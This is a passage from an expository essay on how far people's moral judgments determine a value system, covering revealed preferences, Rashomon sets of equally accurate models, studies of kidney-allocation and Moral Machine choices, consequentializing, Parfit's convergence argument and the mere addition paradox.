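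These are real differences in verdicts. Even if only one ranking fit the judgments, infinitely many functions would, because doubling every score changes the function but not the order of the outcomes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) makes this point about any transformation that preserves the order.

More answers would narrow the range. According to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), one chosen outcome is at least as good as another under every fitting function if and only if the choices reveal this, directly or through a chain of comparisons. Anna could also narrow the range by accepting only concave functions, but she can't determine from her choices whether she should, because any choices that fit the loose kind of ranking in the first statement also fit a concave function, as *New developments in revealed preference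 theory* (2019) explains.

### Two functions that agree only inside the tested range

The next illustration starts from the function that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average answers in their war study. With a civilian weight of 0.61 and *σ* set to 2, it is

√(0.61*c*) + √(0.39*s*).

Now imagine someone who thinks that no number of soldiers can justify killing almost all the civilians. She might use the same function with a cap, so that soldiers saved beyond 40 for each spared civilian add nothing:

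√(0.61*c*) + √(0.39 × the smaller of *s* and 40*c*).

For the uncapped function, the best ratio of soldiers saved to civilians spared is *s*/*c* = *r*² × 0.39/0.61, or about 0.64*r*². The cap makes no difference until this ratio reaches 40, which happens when *r* is about 7.9. In the experiment, *r* ran from 1.17 to 7, so the two functions choose the same compromise throughout the tested range.

Above 7.9 they differ. If *C* civilians are at stake, then *s* = *r*(*C* − *c*). Together with the best ratio, this means the uncapped function spares 1/(1 + 0.64*r*) of the civilians. At *r* = 100 this is 1/65, or about 1.5%.

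Under the capped function, soldiers beyond the fortieth per spared civilian add no value, so its maximum is at *s* = 40*c*. Then *r*(*C* − *c*) = 40*c*, and the share of civilians spared is *r*/(*r* + 40). At *r* = 100 this is 100/140, or about 71%.

| Soldiers saved per civilian killed | Civilians spared, uncapped function | Civilians spared, capped function |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51% | 51% |
| 7 | 18% | 18% |
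| 20 | 7% | 33% |
| 40 | 4% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 71% |

With 1 million civilians and 100 million soldiers at risk, the uncapped function kills about 985,000 civilians and the capped one about 286,000.

The match within the tested range assumes that every compromise is available. Six of the 21 scenarios offered only the extremes, and these would distinguish the functions. The capped function assigns no value to saving soldiers when no civilian is spared, so it always ranks sparing all the civilians higher. The uncapped function ranks saving all the soldiers higher whenever *r* is above about 1.56.

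But a different cap would fit even those six scenarios. Suppose soldiers saved beyond the first 7 million add no value. No scenario put more than 7 million soldiers at risk, so this version matches the uncapped function in all 21. With 1 million civilians and 100 million soldiers at risk, following it would spare 93% of the civilians.

### Models that fit within a margin

People's moral judgments vary too much for any simple function to fit them perfectly, so researchers accept models that fit closely. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing.

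A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that fit about as well as a reference model, which is usually the best one. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, define it as

*R*(*ε*) = {*f* in *F* : err(*f*) ≤ err(*f*₀) + *ε*}.

Here *F* is the class of models under consideration, *f*₀ is the reference model, err is the share of test cases a model gets wrong, and *ε* is the margin. If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and the margin is one percentage point, every model in *F* with an error of 11% or less belongs to the set. The researcher chooses both *F* and *ε*.

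Models in the set can make their mistakes on different cases. Two models that each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong may disagree with each other on as many as 20%. To measure the disagreement between models *f* and *g* that predict probabilities, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, average the gap between their predictions over *n* cases:

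*D*(*f*, *g*) = (1/*n*) Σ |*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *g*(*x*ᵢ)|.

They also use two measures of disagreement across the whole set. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model contradicts the reference model. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model contradicts it. If there are two rivals, and each contradicts the reference model on a different 5 cases out of 100, the discrepancy is 5% and the ambiguity is 10%. Ambiguity is closer to the share of Anna's unjudged cases that are contested.

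### Modelling one person's choices about kidneys

For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues collected enough answers from each participant to fit separate models to the answers from different days. Participants decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In Study One, the patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, their number of child dependents, how much they used to drink and their past serious crimes. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, the hours they could work after the transplant and obesity.

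Each session contained 60 comparisons, and participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons recurred in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repetition harder to notice. The researchers analysed data from the 19 people in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who gave at least 300 answers.

For each recurring comparison, the researchers defined stability as the percentage of times a person chose the patient they chose more often. In Study Two, stability was above 99% for the three comparisons on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% for the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six. Participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the changes.

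Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature. In this model, the odds of choosing patient A over patient B depend on a weighted sum of the differences between them:

log[P(A)/P(B)] = Σ *β*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ).

The numbers *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ describe the two patients on feature *j*, and *β*ⱼ is the weight the person gives that feature. Suppose Anna's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.8 for each dependent. If patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, but B has one more dependent, the sum is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, and Anna chooses A about 55% of the time. In the controversial comparisons, people's choices were more stable when the model put the two patients further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54).

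The researchers then tested whether models fitted to different sessions agreed about new cases. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and logistic regressions, which resemble the Bradley-Terry model. They compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million pairs in Study Two. The table shows the average agreement.

| Models compared | Study One, random forests | Study One, logistic regressions | Study Two, random forests | Study Two, logistic regressions |
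|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75% | 80% | 73% | 78% |
| Different sessions of one person | 81% | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| Different sessions answered by a fixed artificial rule | 88% | 90% | 89% | 89% |

The last row is a control. In Study Two, the artificial rule gave the kidney to the patient who had waited longer. It broke ties in favor of the patient with more elderly dependents, then the one who would gain more years of life, then the less obese one, then the one who could work longer hours. Boerstler and colleagues applied this rule to the scenarios that the real participants had seen and fitted new models to its answers.

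The artificial rule never changed and was applied without error, yet the random forests fitted to its different sessions disagreed on 11% of pairs, or more than 650,000. Sixty answers are too few for a model to recover even a simple rule completely, so models fitted to different sets of 60 make different guesses about the remaining pairs. Models fitted to different sessions of a real person disagreed on 20% of pairs. Limited data alone could therefore account for roughly half of that disagreement, although real people's rules may be easier or harder to recover than the artificial one.

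The researchers conclude that participants changed how they made decisions from one session to the next, which could explain the rest of the disagreement. Participants may instead have kept to one rule and made occasional slips, which the artificial judge never made.

The small gap between the first two rows is also hard to interpret, because the models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions, up to ten times as much data as the single-session models. With equal amounts of data, the gap between people's agreement with themselves across sessions and their agreement with strangers would probably have been larger.

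Boerstler and colleagues also checked whether the choice among well-fitting models affected their results. They reshuffled each participant's data 30 times and compared the best resulting model with others that were 4% to 6% less accurate. The models agreed on 90% to 98% of pairs, which reassured the researchers. But they compared only models of the same type, fitted to much the same answers, so the check could not show how far models of different types would diverge.

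### Different rules with nearly the same accuracy

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) later compared twelve kinds of model on the same kidney data. The researchers fitted each kind to each participant's answers and tested it on answers they had held back. In Study Two the best kind was right 90% of the time on average, and six of the twelve were within two percentage points of that. These six included a logistic regression, a model based on how long people took to answer, and two versions of the researchers' own model. Their model first simplifies each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependents to whether the patient has any, and then adds up the results.

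One participant in Study One shows how much such models can differ. The researchers' model was right about 78% of the time and the logistic regression about 76%, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated tests. In the logistic regression, each additional dependent counted equally. In the researchers' model, having any dependents mattered much more than how many there were, and life gained mattered only for patients with none. The participant never saw a patient with more than two dependents. If one patient had six dependents and another had one, the logistic regression would give the difference five times the weight of a single dependent, while a rule based only on whether a patient has dependents would treat the two alike.

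Cousins and colleagues prefer their model because it resembles the rules of thumb that people report using. They tested it on simulated participants whose rules they knew, including one that applied cut-offs with some random noise. Their model recovered the cut-offs and was right 76% of the time, but a logistic regression, which cannot represent a cut-off, was right 74% of the time. Near-best accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right form. People's own accounts of their reasons may help decide between models, although those accounts are often mistaken.

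### Models of millions of decisions

The kidney models had at most 600 answers per person. A much larger dataset comes from the Moral Machine, an online game that has collected about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used 12.5 million of these decisions, in which an empty car has to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Its simple model gave each kind of character a value, added up the values on each side, and subtracted penalties if the group was crossing illegally or if sparing it required the car to swerve. The paper compared this model with a neural network that could combine the same information in any way.

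The simple model predicted 76.3% of decisions correctly and the network 77.4%, but on some dilemmas they predicted opposite choices. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and can swerve to hit a cat crossing legally. Players spared the woman 78% of the time. The network predicted 80%, but the simple model predicted only 41%, because the two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat.

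In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths repeated the comparison with 15.2 million decisions and used the network to improve the simple model. They looked for dilemmas where the two models disagreed most, worked out what the simple model was missing, and added it. The first additions included a principle of favouring humans over animals, and later ones covered combinations of features. After four rounds, both models predicted 76.8% of decisions correctly.

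One addition to the simple model stopped the principle of favouring humans from protecting criminals, which made the model more accurate. In a follow-up experiment, people were less willing to save a criminal from the car instead of a dog than to save other humans instead of a dog. A model built to predict people's judgments has to include this pattern, but someone extending those judgments into a value system would first have to decide whether it is a value or an error.

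More recent work has reached similar accuracy. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on another subset of the Moral Machine data. The version they chose was 77.1% accurate on dilemmas left out of its training, and versions with other sizes and settings ranged from 76.5% to 77.5%. The chosen version's answers also depended partly on which group came first in the input, so the researchers averaged its predictions over both orders.

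Accuracy stalls near this level mainly because the players disagree. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, even a table of the more common answer to each dilemma was right only 80.4% of the time. This table fits the majority's answers as closely as possible, but it can't predict answers to a dilemma that nobody has faced.

The network also needed a lot of data to beat the simple models. The simple models did better with as few decisions as a typical laboratory study collects, and the network overtook them only after about 100,000 decisions. A single person provides far fewer, since a typical session contains 13 dilemmas, according to *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018). The researchers could make the comparison that revealed the missing principle about humans and animals only because they had pooled many people's answers.

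### Whether more data would settle it

Anna could answer more questions. In the war example, one question about a case where each civilian death saves 100 soldiers would be enough to tell the capped function from the uncapped one. If Anna knew that her function had the general form that Guzmán and colleagues fitted, she could find it from two exact answers. The best ratio under that form is *s*/*c* = *r*^*σ*(1 − *α*)/*α*, so compromises at two values of *r* determine both *σ* and *α*.

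But Anna cannot tell from her answers that she has a function of this form. After testing ratios up to 100, she could still add a cap at 6,400 soldiers per spared civilian, which would take effect only at ratios just above 100. Each new question moves the possible disagreement to higher ratios but does not rule it out.

Assuming the wrong form causes a different problem, which asking more questions does not fix. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose moral choices followed one kind of model while the software learning from them assumed another. When the person used a small decision tree and the software fitted weighted sums, more questions led at best to the most accurate weighted sum, which still made many mistakes. Choosing each question based on earlier answers did not solve this, and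 when the mismatch was large, it worked about as well as asking questions at random.

To measure Anna's weights precisely, a researcher has to ask about patients she considers nearly equal, but Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were least stable in such close calls. Repeating the questions would help only if Anna has precise weights, and a person who wavers between several rankings may not have them.

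Where people can judge enough similar cases, though, new answers can greatly reduce disagreement between models. Haghighat and colleagues repeatedly take the two models that disagree most, check them against answers held back from training, and adjust the less accurate one. Across several datasets, this often brought disagreement close to zero with little loss of accuracy. Some of that agreement arises because the method moves the less accurate model towards the average of all the models as well as towards the correct answers.

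The method needs known answers to cases like the disputed ones. Researchers can collect such answers for cases involving kidney patients, but there may be none to collect for cases that people find hard to imagine or have no firm view about. Those are often the cases people want to extrapolate to.

### Whether simplicity would settle it

Anna might instead choose the simplest model that fits, much as scientists reject unnecessary additions to their theories. That would be the uncapped function, since the cap requires an extra number that none of the compromises in the tested range support. But when each civilian death saves 100 soldiers, more than 98% of the civilians die under the uncapped function. Someone who finds this unacceptable has a moral reason to add the cap, and may well trust that reason more than a general preference for simple theories.

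Statisticians have more exact ways of rewarding simplicity. The Akaike information criterion, for example, gives a model a worse score for each adjustable number it contains. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, the network had more than 3,000 adjustable numbers and the early simple model had only 22. The network still scored better, because with millions of decisions even a tiny gain in fit outweighed the penalty. After four rounds of improvement, the simple model and the network had the same score to three decimal places.

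Even a strict limit on complexity may leave many models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) argues that a large Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data about equally well, usually contains many simple models. If every complicated model has a simple one close to it, then complicated models that fit well but differ greatly from each other must be close to different simple ones. The paper also cites proofs that, in certain cases, noisier data produce larger Rashomon sets. If the same is true of moral judgments, people's unstable answers would increase the number of models that fit.

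Their examples come from other subjects. For a well-known dataset on whether criminal defendants reoffend, an algorithm listed the 1,365 best small decision trees, but these may not disagree much, since many may differ only in a minor branch. A dataset on loan defaults gives clearer evidence of differences between models. Logistic regression was right 73% of the time and another easily understood model 74%, but they relied on different information. Scrambling the figures for the share of available credit each borrower was using increased the logistic regression's loss, a measure of its errors, by 23% but made no measurable difference to the other model.

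## Moral theories that give the same verdicts for different reasons

More answers from Anna would rule out many of the models that fit the answers she has already given. But suppose she had a verdict on every possible case, and no two verdicts conflicted. Two theories could still match all her verdicts and disagree about why the acts are right or wrong.

In *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* (2025), Marius Baumann compares the problem of choosing between moral theories that give the same verdicts with a problem in the philosophy of science. Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine argued that theories that make very different claims about the hidden makeup of the world may fit all the available evidence equally well. In Baumann's analogy, considered judgments about cases take the place of the evidence. A moral theory has to match and explain these judgments, and two theories can match them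 equally well while giving explanations that cannot both be true.

Textbooks usually present the main moral traditions as disagreeing about both verdicts and explanations. Kantians appeal to respect for persons, consequentialists to the value of outcomes, and contractualists to principles that people could agree on. Baumann suggests that these traditions may sometimes disagree only about explanations. His thesis does not depend on gaps or vagueness in people's judgments, which might be good enough to identify the correct theory if no other theory accounted for them equally well.

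Baumann credits the first explicit statement of the analogy to Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, who also put it in formal terms. Let *R*(*K*) be the set of options that a theory permits in a choice situation *K*. To represent the theory's reasons, Dietrich and List add the set of properties that matter in *K* and a relation ⊵ that ranks sets of properties by weight. If *N*(*x*, *K*) is the set of relevant properties that option *x* has in *K*, then

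*R*(*K*) = {*x* available in *K* : *N*(*x*, *K*) ⊵ *N*(*y*, *K*) for every available *y*}.

The theory permits an option if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every alternative. The reasons determine the verdicts, but different reasons can give the same verdicts. Ethical egoism, the view that everyone should pursue their own welfare, is a simple example. In one version, only Anna's welfare matters when Anna chooses, and only Ben's matters when Ben chooses. In another, the same property matters for everybody, namely the welfare of whoever is choosing. Both versions permit the same acts.

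### Writing the act into the outcome

In 1993, the philosopher James Dreier described a general method, which he called consequentializing, for producing such pairs. The method counts whatever a non-consequentialist theory treats as relevant as part of an act's consequences. The motive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that many people find it attractive to judge acts by their outcomes but cannot accept the verdicts of utilitarianism, the best-known theory that does so.

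Under one moral rule, nobody may kill one person to prevent someone else from killing two. For example, Anna may not kill one person even if Ben will otherwise kill two others. Consequentializers start by counting the act as part of its own outcome. They use a broad sense of "outcome" that includes everything that would be true if the act were performed, so it covers the fact that Anna has killed someone as well as what the killing causes, such as a death and the grief of relatives. They can then rank outcomes by giving each killing a value of −1.

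This does not yet reproduce the rule, because one killing is less bad than two. Making Anna's killings count triple gives the right verdict for her. But if Ben had to kill one person to stop Anna from killing two, the same ranking would require him to kill. Giving each agent a separate ranking, in which that agent's own killings count triple, solves this problem.

| How killings count | Anna kills one | Anna refrains, Ben kills two | Ben kills one | Ben refrains, Anna kills two |
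|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Anna's count triple | −3 | −2 | −1 | −6 |
| The chooser's own count triple | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 |

Only the last row gives both of them a better score for refraining. It matches a moderate version of the rule, because Anna would have to kill one person if Ben were otherwise going to kill four. An absolute ban needs a heavier weight on the agent's own killings. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) describes such a ban on lying, in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies.

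The recipe relies on the idea that an outcome can be better relative to Anna without being better for her, since she may gain nothing by refraining. Another philosopher, Mark Schroeder, objects that he understands "good" and "good for" but not this third notion, so he cannot see the appeal of a theory on which people should maximize it. Dreier replies that a strong chess move is good relative to the player who makes it, although her opponent would not call it good and winning may not improve her life. Baumann, who discusses the exchange in the chapter *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, regards the matter as unsettled. The chess example shows that people can understand relative rankings, but it doesn't show that such a ranking explains why killing is wrong, because the player's existing aim of winning is what makes her move good.

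### The reverse construction

Non-consequentialists can copy consequentialist theories too. In another chapter, *Going Algorithmic*, Baumann combines other philosophers' suggestions into a method for doing this. It starts with the verdicts of utilitarianism, which requires whatever produces the most total welfare, and turns each verdict into a directive to do a certain act in a certain type of situation. Shelly Kagan dismissed a similar list as a shopping list. Baumann proposes to shorten it with general duties, such as duties to keep promises and to help others, which can outweigh one another. Where utilitarianism requires breaking a promise in order to help someone, the duty to help outweighs the duty to keep the promise in the copied theory.

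A theory built to copy another theory's verdicts still needs an explanation for them. Kantians hold that people must treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. Douglas Portmore suggests that a Kantian could add that treating humanity as an end consists in weighing everyone's interests equally in maximizing total utility. The resulting theory would give the same verdicts as utilitarianism but explain them in Kantian terms.

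This works only with principles that leave room for interpretation. Baumann notes that a theory on which acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people could not match utilitarianism's verdicts, because utilitarianism would sometimes require the chosen people to suffer for others. The Kantian principle is more flexible because it is unclear exactly which acts treat people as ends. But this flexibility also weakens the explanation, since a principle that fits almost any verdict gives little reason to expect one over another.

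If both recipes always work, every plausible theory has a rival with the same verdicts. Many philosophers are unimpressed by these rivals. Robert Nozick called an early version of the idea gimmicky, and Paul Hurley objects that the ranking of outcomes may be an "explanatory fifth wheel", because the original theory already determines which acts are right. Portmore answers that someone could arrive at the same ranking independently, by bringing her judgments about outcomes and about acts into reflective equilibrium. That is a good defence of any ranking a person would accept on reflection, but not of every ranking the recipe can generate. The rivals also tend to be complicated, because each feature that is relevant in the original theory becomes another item in the rival's account of what is good.

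### Theories that resist the recipe

Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories cannot be consequentialized at all. If every theory could be, he reasons, the claim that right acts maximize the good would tell us no more than that right acts are right. He defines a theory as consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds always places the permitted options at the top. For choices among finitely many options, he proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

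- **Agent neutrality:** any two people choosing between the same worlds may choose the same ones.
- **No moral dilemmas:** every choice includes at least one permitted option.
- **Dominance:** if a theory permits *x* and forbids *y* in one choice, it never permits *y* when *x* is available.

The rule against killing violates agent neutrality. Given a choice between a world where Anna kills someone and a world where Ben does, the rule requires Anna to choose the one where Ben kills, and Ben to choose the one where Anna kills. A theory of absolute rights creates dilemmas if people sometimes cannot avoid violating a right.

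Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is a form of utilitarianism that permits any option with at least 80% as much welfare as the best one. In a choice between worlds with welfare levels of 120, 100 and 80, it permits the first two and forbids the third, because 80% of 120 is 96. If a world at 60 replaces the world at 120, the theory permits both 100 and 80. It treats 100 as better than 80 in the first choice but not in the second, and no fixed ranking can do both. Dietrich and List find the same pattern in table manners. A polite guest may take the medium slice of cake when a bigger one is available, but not when it is the biggest left.

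Consequentializers can reply that the ranking may vary with the agent, as in the last row of the table. Brown answers that many different rankings would then fit the same verdicts. Nobody has to choose between one world from Anna's standpoint and another from Ben's, so comparisons between standpoints can change without affecting any verdict. He concludes that such theories give each person a different thing to maximize, rather than a single good for everyone to pursue. A consequentializer can accept this and still recover every verdict, so the dispute on this point is mainly about which theories should be called "consequentialist".

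Rankings that vary with the available options raise a more serious problem. Dietrich and List point out that if the description of an option includes the whole choice situation, no option ever occurs in two situations. Every set of verdicts will then fit some ranking, but that ranking will only restate the verdicts. A less detailed description avoids this in the cake example. Ranking "taking the biggest slice on offer" below the alternatives gives the right verdict for any set of slices of different sizes, including sets nobody has considered.

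Baumann adds that consequentialism would not be empty even if it could match any verdict, because consequentialists would still explain the verdicts by the value of outcomes. Brown defines consequentialism by its verdicts alone, to make consequentializing as easy as possible.

### Parfit's three theories

Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) argues for agreement between moral traditions without using a recipe for copying verdicts. Parfit develops what he considers the best version of each of three theories:

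- **Kantian:** everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
- **Contractualist:** everyone ought to follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, a formula he takes from T. M. Scanlon.
- **Rule consequentialist:** everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.

Parfit argues that the Kantian theory leads to the rule consequentialist one. Everyone has impartial reasons to want things to go best, and these reasons favour the principles that would have the best results. Some people would do worse under those principles and so have personal reasons to prefer different ones, but Parfit argues that these reasons are never strong enough to make it irrational to will the best principles. Everyone could therefore rationally will them. He also argues that no significantly worse principles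 pass this test, because some people would have both impartial and personal reasons against them. The Kantian theory therefore supports the same principles as rule consequentialism. Parfit argues that these are also the principles nobody could reasonably reject, and he compares the three traditions to climbers on different sides of one mountain.

The argument depends heavily on the premise about personal reasons. If the best principles would require a mother to let her own child die so that several strangers could live, she may have decisive reason not to will them. The argument would fail if even one person had such a reason, because the Kantian formula requires that *everyone* could will the principles.

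Even if Parfit's argument succeeds, it covers only some moral theories. It leaves out virtue ethics and act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results. Act consequentialism is the form of consequentialism most opposed to the other traditions, and Parfit later reconciled it with them only in part. He also classifies his Kantian theory as a kind of contractualism, so its agreement with Scanlon's contractualism is less surprising.

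Parfit hoped to answer sceptics who infer from deep moral disagreement that there are no moral truths (Baumann, *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, 2018). Agreement about principles would remove much of that disagreement, but it would leave three explanations of why acts are right. For example, on the Kantian theory an act is right because it follows from principles that everyone could will, while on the consequentialist theory it is right because it follows from principles with the best results. Simplicity is unlikely to decide between the theories, since they share all the principles that apply to particular cases and differ only in one fundamental claim. In *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge* (2022), Baumann argues that this gives sceptics a new argument, because if the traditions agree about what is right, we cannot use their verdicts to tell which explanation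 is correct.

### One value system or several

If two systems count as distinct only when their verdicts differ, theories that agree on every possible case count as one system. Dreier defends this way of counting and compares such theories to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which describe the same temperature with different numbers. In his view, calling an outcome good adds nothing to the claim that people should choose it, so a consequentialist theory built to match another theory's verdicts differs from it only in wording. He acknowledges that most people find it implausible that verdicts are all that matters in a moral theory.

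One reason to disagree is that two theories can give the same verdict but explain it differently. Frances Kamm holds that it is wrong to kill one person to prevent more killings because people have the moral status of being inviolable. Andrew Schroeder points out, in a passage Baumann quotes, that Anna can violate a person but cannot change whether the person is inviolable. Her act therefore cannot produce more or less inviolability. The consequentialist copy has to say instead that killing is wrong for Anna because a killing by her is especially bad relative to her. The philosopher Emet objects that this makes her refusal look like moral fastidiousness, as if she mainly wanted to keep her own record clean. Many people who would refuse to kill would say that their reason concerns the victim.

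People can also agree about what someone should do but disagree about whether it is wrong. In an example from Michael Walzer, a president must decide whether to have a captured terrorist tortured to prevent a series of attacks. Some philosophers think he should do it even though it would be wrong. Consequentialists who think he should do it conclude that it is right, so the two groups could disagree about whether he should feel guilty afterwards.

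Real people never have verdicts on every possible case, so the explanation they choose for their existing verdicts can affect how they judge new cases. Suppose Anna has judged only cases in which she could kill one person to stop somebody else from killing two. Her verdicts fit both inviolability and the ranking in which her own killings count triple. She then considers a case in which she poisoned two people yesterday and can save them today only by killing a third. If she refrains, she will have killed two people, which scores −6. If she kills the third person, she will have killed one, which scores −3. The ranking therefore requires her to kill the third person, but inviolability forbids it, because that person's status does not depend on who poisoned the other two.

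A consequentializer can restore the agreement by making the ranking relative to time as well as to the agent, so that only killings Anna commits now count triple. The two poisonings then score −2 in total, and refraining becomes the better option. Consequentializers make this change because they know the theory they are copying forbids the act. Anna has no theory to copy and no verdict on the case, so to choose between the two versions of the ranking, she has to ask why she refused to kill in the earlier cases.

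Copies made by the reverse recipe are even more likely to diverge from their originals, because they reproduce verdicts without the features that produced them. Baumann gives conscious artificial intelligence as an example of a case that nobody has yet had to judge. If such a system could suffer, utilitarianism would already apply to it, but a list of duties drawn up from earlier cases might not.

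The theories also diverge over risk, which Brown leaves out for simplicity. Suppose Anna can stop Ben from killing one person, but only by doing something with a one-in-five chance of killing a bystander. If she multiplies each value by its probability, acting scores −0.6 and refraining scores −1, so her ranking favours acting. Someone who thinks inviolability also protects people from serious risks of death would refuse. If Anna used the ranking that copies an absolute ban in the same way, it would be far more restrictive. It gives her own killings infinite disvalue, so any added chance of killing someone would outweigh every finite benefit, and she could not drive a sick friend to hospital.

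Finally, Anna's reason for a verdict affects what she should revise when she changes her mind. Suppose she becomes convinced that a killing by her is no worse than a killing by anyone else, even relative to her. If she refused to kill one person to prevent two killings only because she thought a killing by her was worse, she has lost her reason and may have to give up the verdict. If she refused because people are inviolable, she can keep the verdict. This applies even to theories that agree on every possible case, so Anna can safely treat them as one value system only if she is sure she will never need to revise it.

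## Ways to resolve contradictions among firm judgments

Anna can be sure of all her judgments and still have to revise some of them, because firm judgments can contradict each other. A familiar example comes from Peter Singer's work on poverty. Suppose Anna believes that:

- it is wrong to let a child drown in a pond in order to keep an expensive pair of shoes dry;
- it is not wrong to buy the shoes, although a charity could save a child abroad with the same money;
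- there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Any two of these beliefs are compatible, but the three cannot all be true. They form a minimal contradictory set, meaning a set of judgments that cannot all be true, but where removing any one makes the rest consistent. A minimal repair is a set of judgments that Anna can give up to remove all her contradictions, and that includes none she could keep while still doing so. Here she has three minimal repairs, each of which gives up one of the three beliefs.

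Whichever belief she gives up, the two she keeps imply that it is false. If she keeps her verdict on the pond and still sees no difference between the cases, she has to conclude that buying the shoes is wrong. If she keeps both verdicts, she has to conclude that there is a relevant difference, but the verdicts don't determine what it is. It might be distance, or the number of other people who could help. These differences would lead to different verdicts on new cases, so giving up the belief that the cases are alike can lead to several value systems.

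### How repairs multiply

Now suppose Anna has five conflicts of three judgments each, and the conflicts are independent: they have no judgments in common, and settling one does not affect the others. She has three choices in each, so the number of minimal repairs is

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3^5 = 243.

Ten such conflicts would allow 59,049.

The number of minimal repairs is smaller when conflicts overlap. Suppose each of the five conflicts involves a duty to help someone nearby, the lack of a duty to help someone far away, and the same general principle that distance makes no moral difference. Anna can remove all five contradictions by giving up the principle. If she keeps it, she has to change one of the two verdicts in each conflict, which she can do in 2^5 = 32 ways, for a total of 33 minimal repairs.

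Most of the 33 repairs still settle the five conflicts in different ways. In one, Anna has to rescue drowning children everywhere but does not have to feed starving people anywhere. If she wants one principle about helping people to cover all five conflicts, she has to settle them all in the same way, which leaves only three repairs. Either she has to help everyone in the ten cases, she has to help only the people nearby, or she does not have to help anyone.

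This reduction depends on her view that the five conflicts are alike. If she thinks that rescuing people from danger and relieving poverty are separate duties, she could settle each group of conflicts in its own way, which allows nine combinations. A principle that settles one conflict may also contradict firm judgments about cases that were not in conflict before. The best-studied examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

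### The mere addition paradox

Derek Parfit presented the mere addition paradox in 1984. To put it in numbers, let a person's lifetime welfare be zero if the life is neutral for them, and above zero if it is worth living. Compare three populations:

- **A** has one million people at welfare 100.
- **A+** has the same million at 100 and another million at 40.
- **B** has two million people at 75.

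Many people are inclined to accept three judgments about the populations A, A+ and B. The mere addition judgment is that A+ is not worse than A, since its extra people have lives worth living and make nobody else worse off. The equality judgment is that B is better than A+, because it has the same number of people, a higher average and no inequality. The quality judgment is that A is better than B, because everyone in A has a better life. But if A is better than B and B is better than A+, then by transitivity A is better than A+, which contradicts the mere addition judgment.

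Some people will give up the quality judgment without much regret, since lives at 75 are still good. That becomes harder if the steps are repeated. Each round doubles the population by adding people with 40% of the existing people's welfare, then replaces everyone with the same number of equally well-off people, at 75% of the level the existing people had when the round began. After 16 rounds there are about 65.5 billion people with a welfare of 1. If every step is acceptable, and every pair of populations can be ranked, this population is better than A. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

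The longer argument has 32 judgments about individual steps and one final judgment that A is better than the enormous population. Anna could avoid the contradiction by rejecting any one of them, such as the one about the seventh addition. But she would need a reason to treat that addition differently from the sixth, and a general principle about additions would not provide one. Rocché's *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction* quotes Parfit as saying that people who want to avoid the paradox must find A+ worse than A without considering the rest of the argument.

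*Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out that the paradox affects not just utilitarians but anyone who thinks we have some obligation to make the world better, because we can assume that promises, rights and other considerations do not decide between these populations.

Three well-known theories settle the conflict. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, and the average view divides that total by the number of people. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding, so an extra life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above that level. The table uses a critical level of 60 and includes a fourth population, C, which adds a million people at 70 to A.

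| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare | Total above a critical level of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 | 40 million |
| A+: A and 1 million at 40 | 140 million | 70 | 20 million |
| B: 2 million at 75 | 150 million | 75 | 30 million |
| C: A and 1 million at 70 | 170 million | 85 | 50 million |

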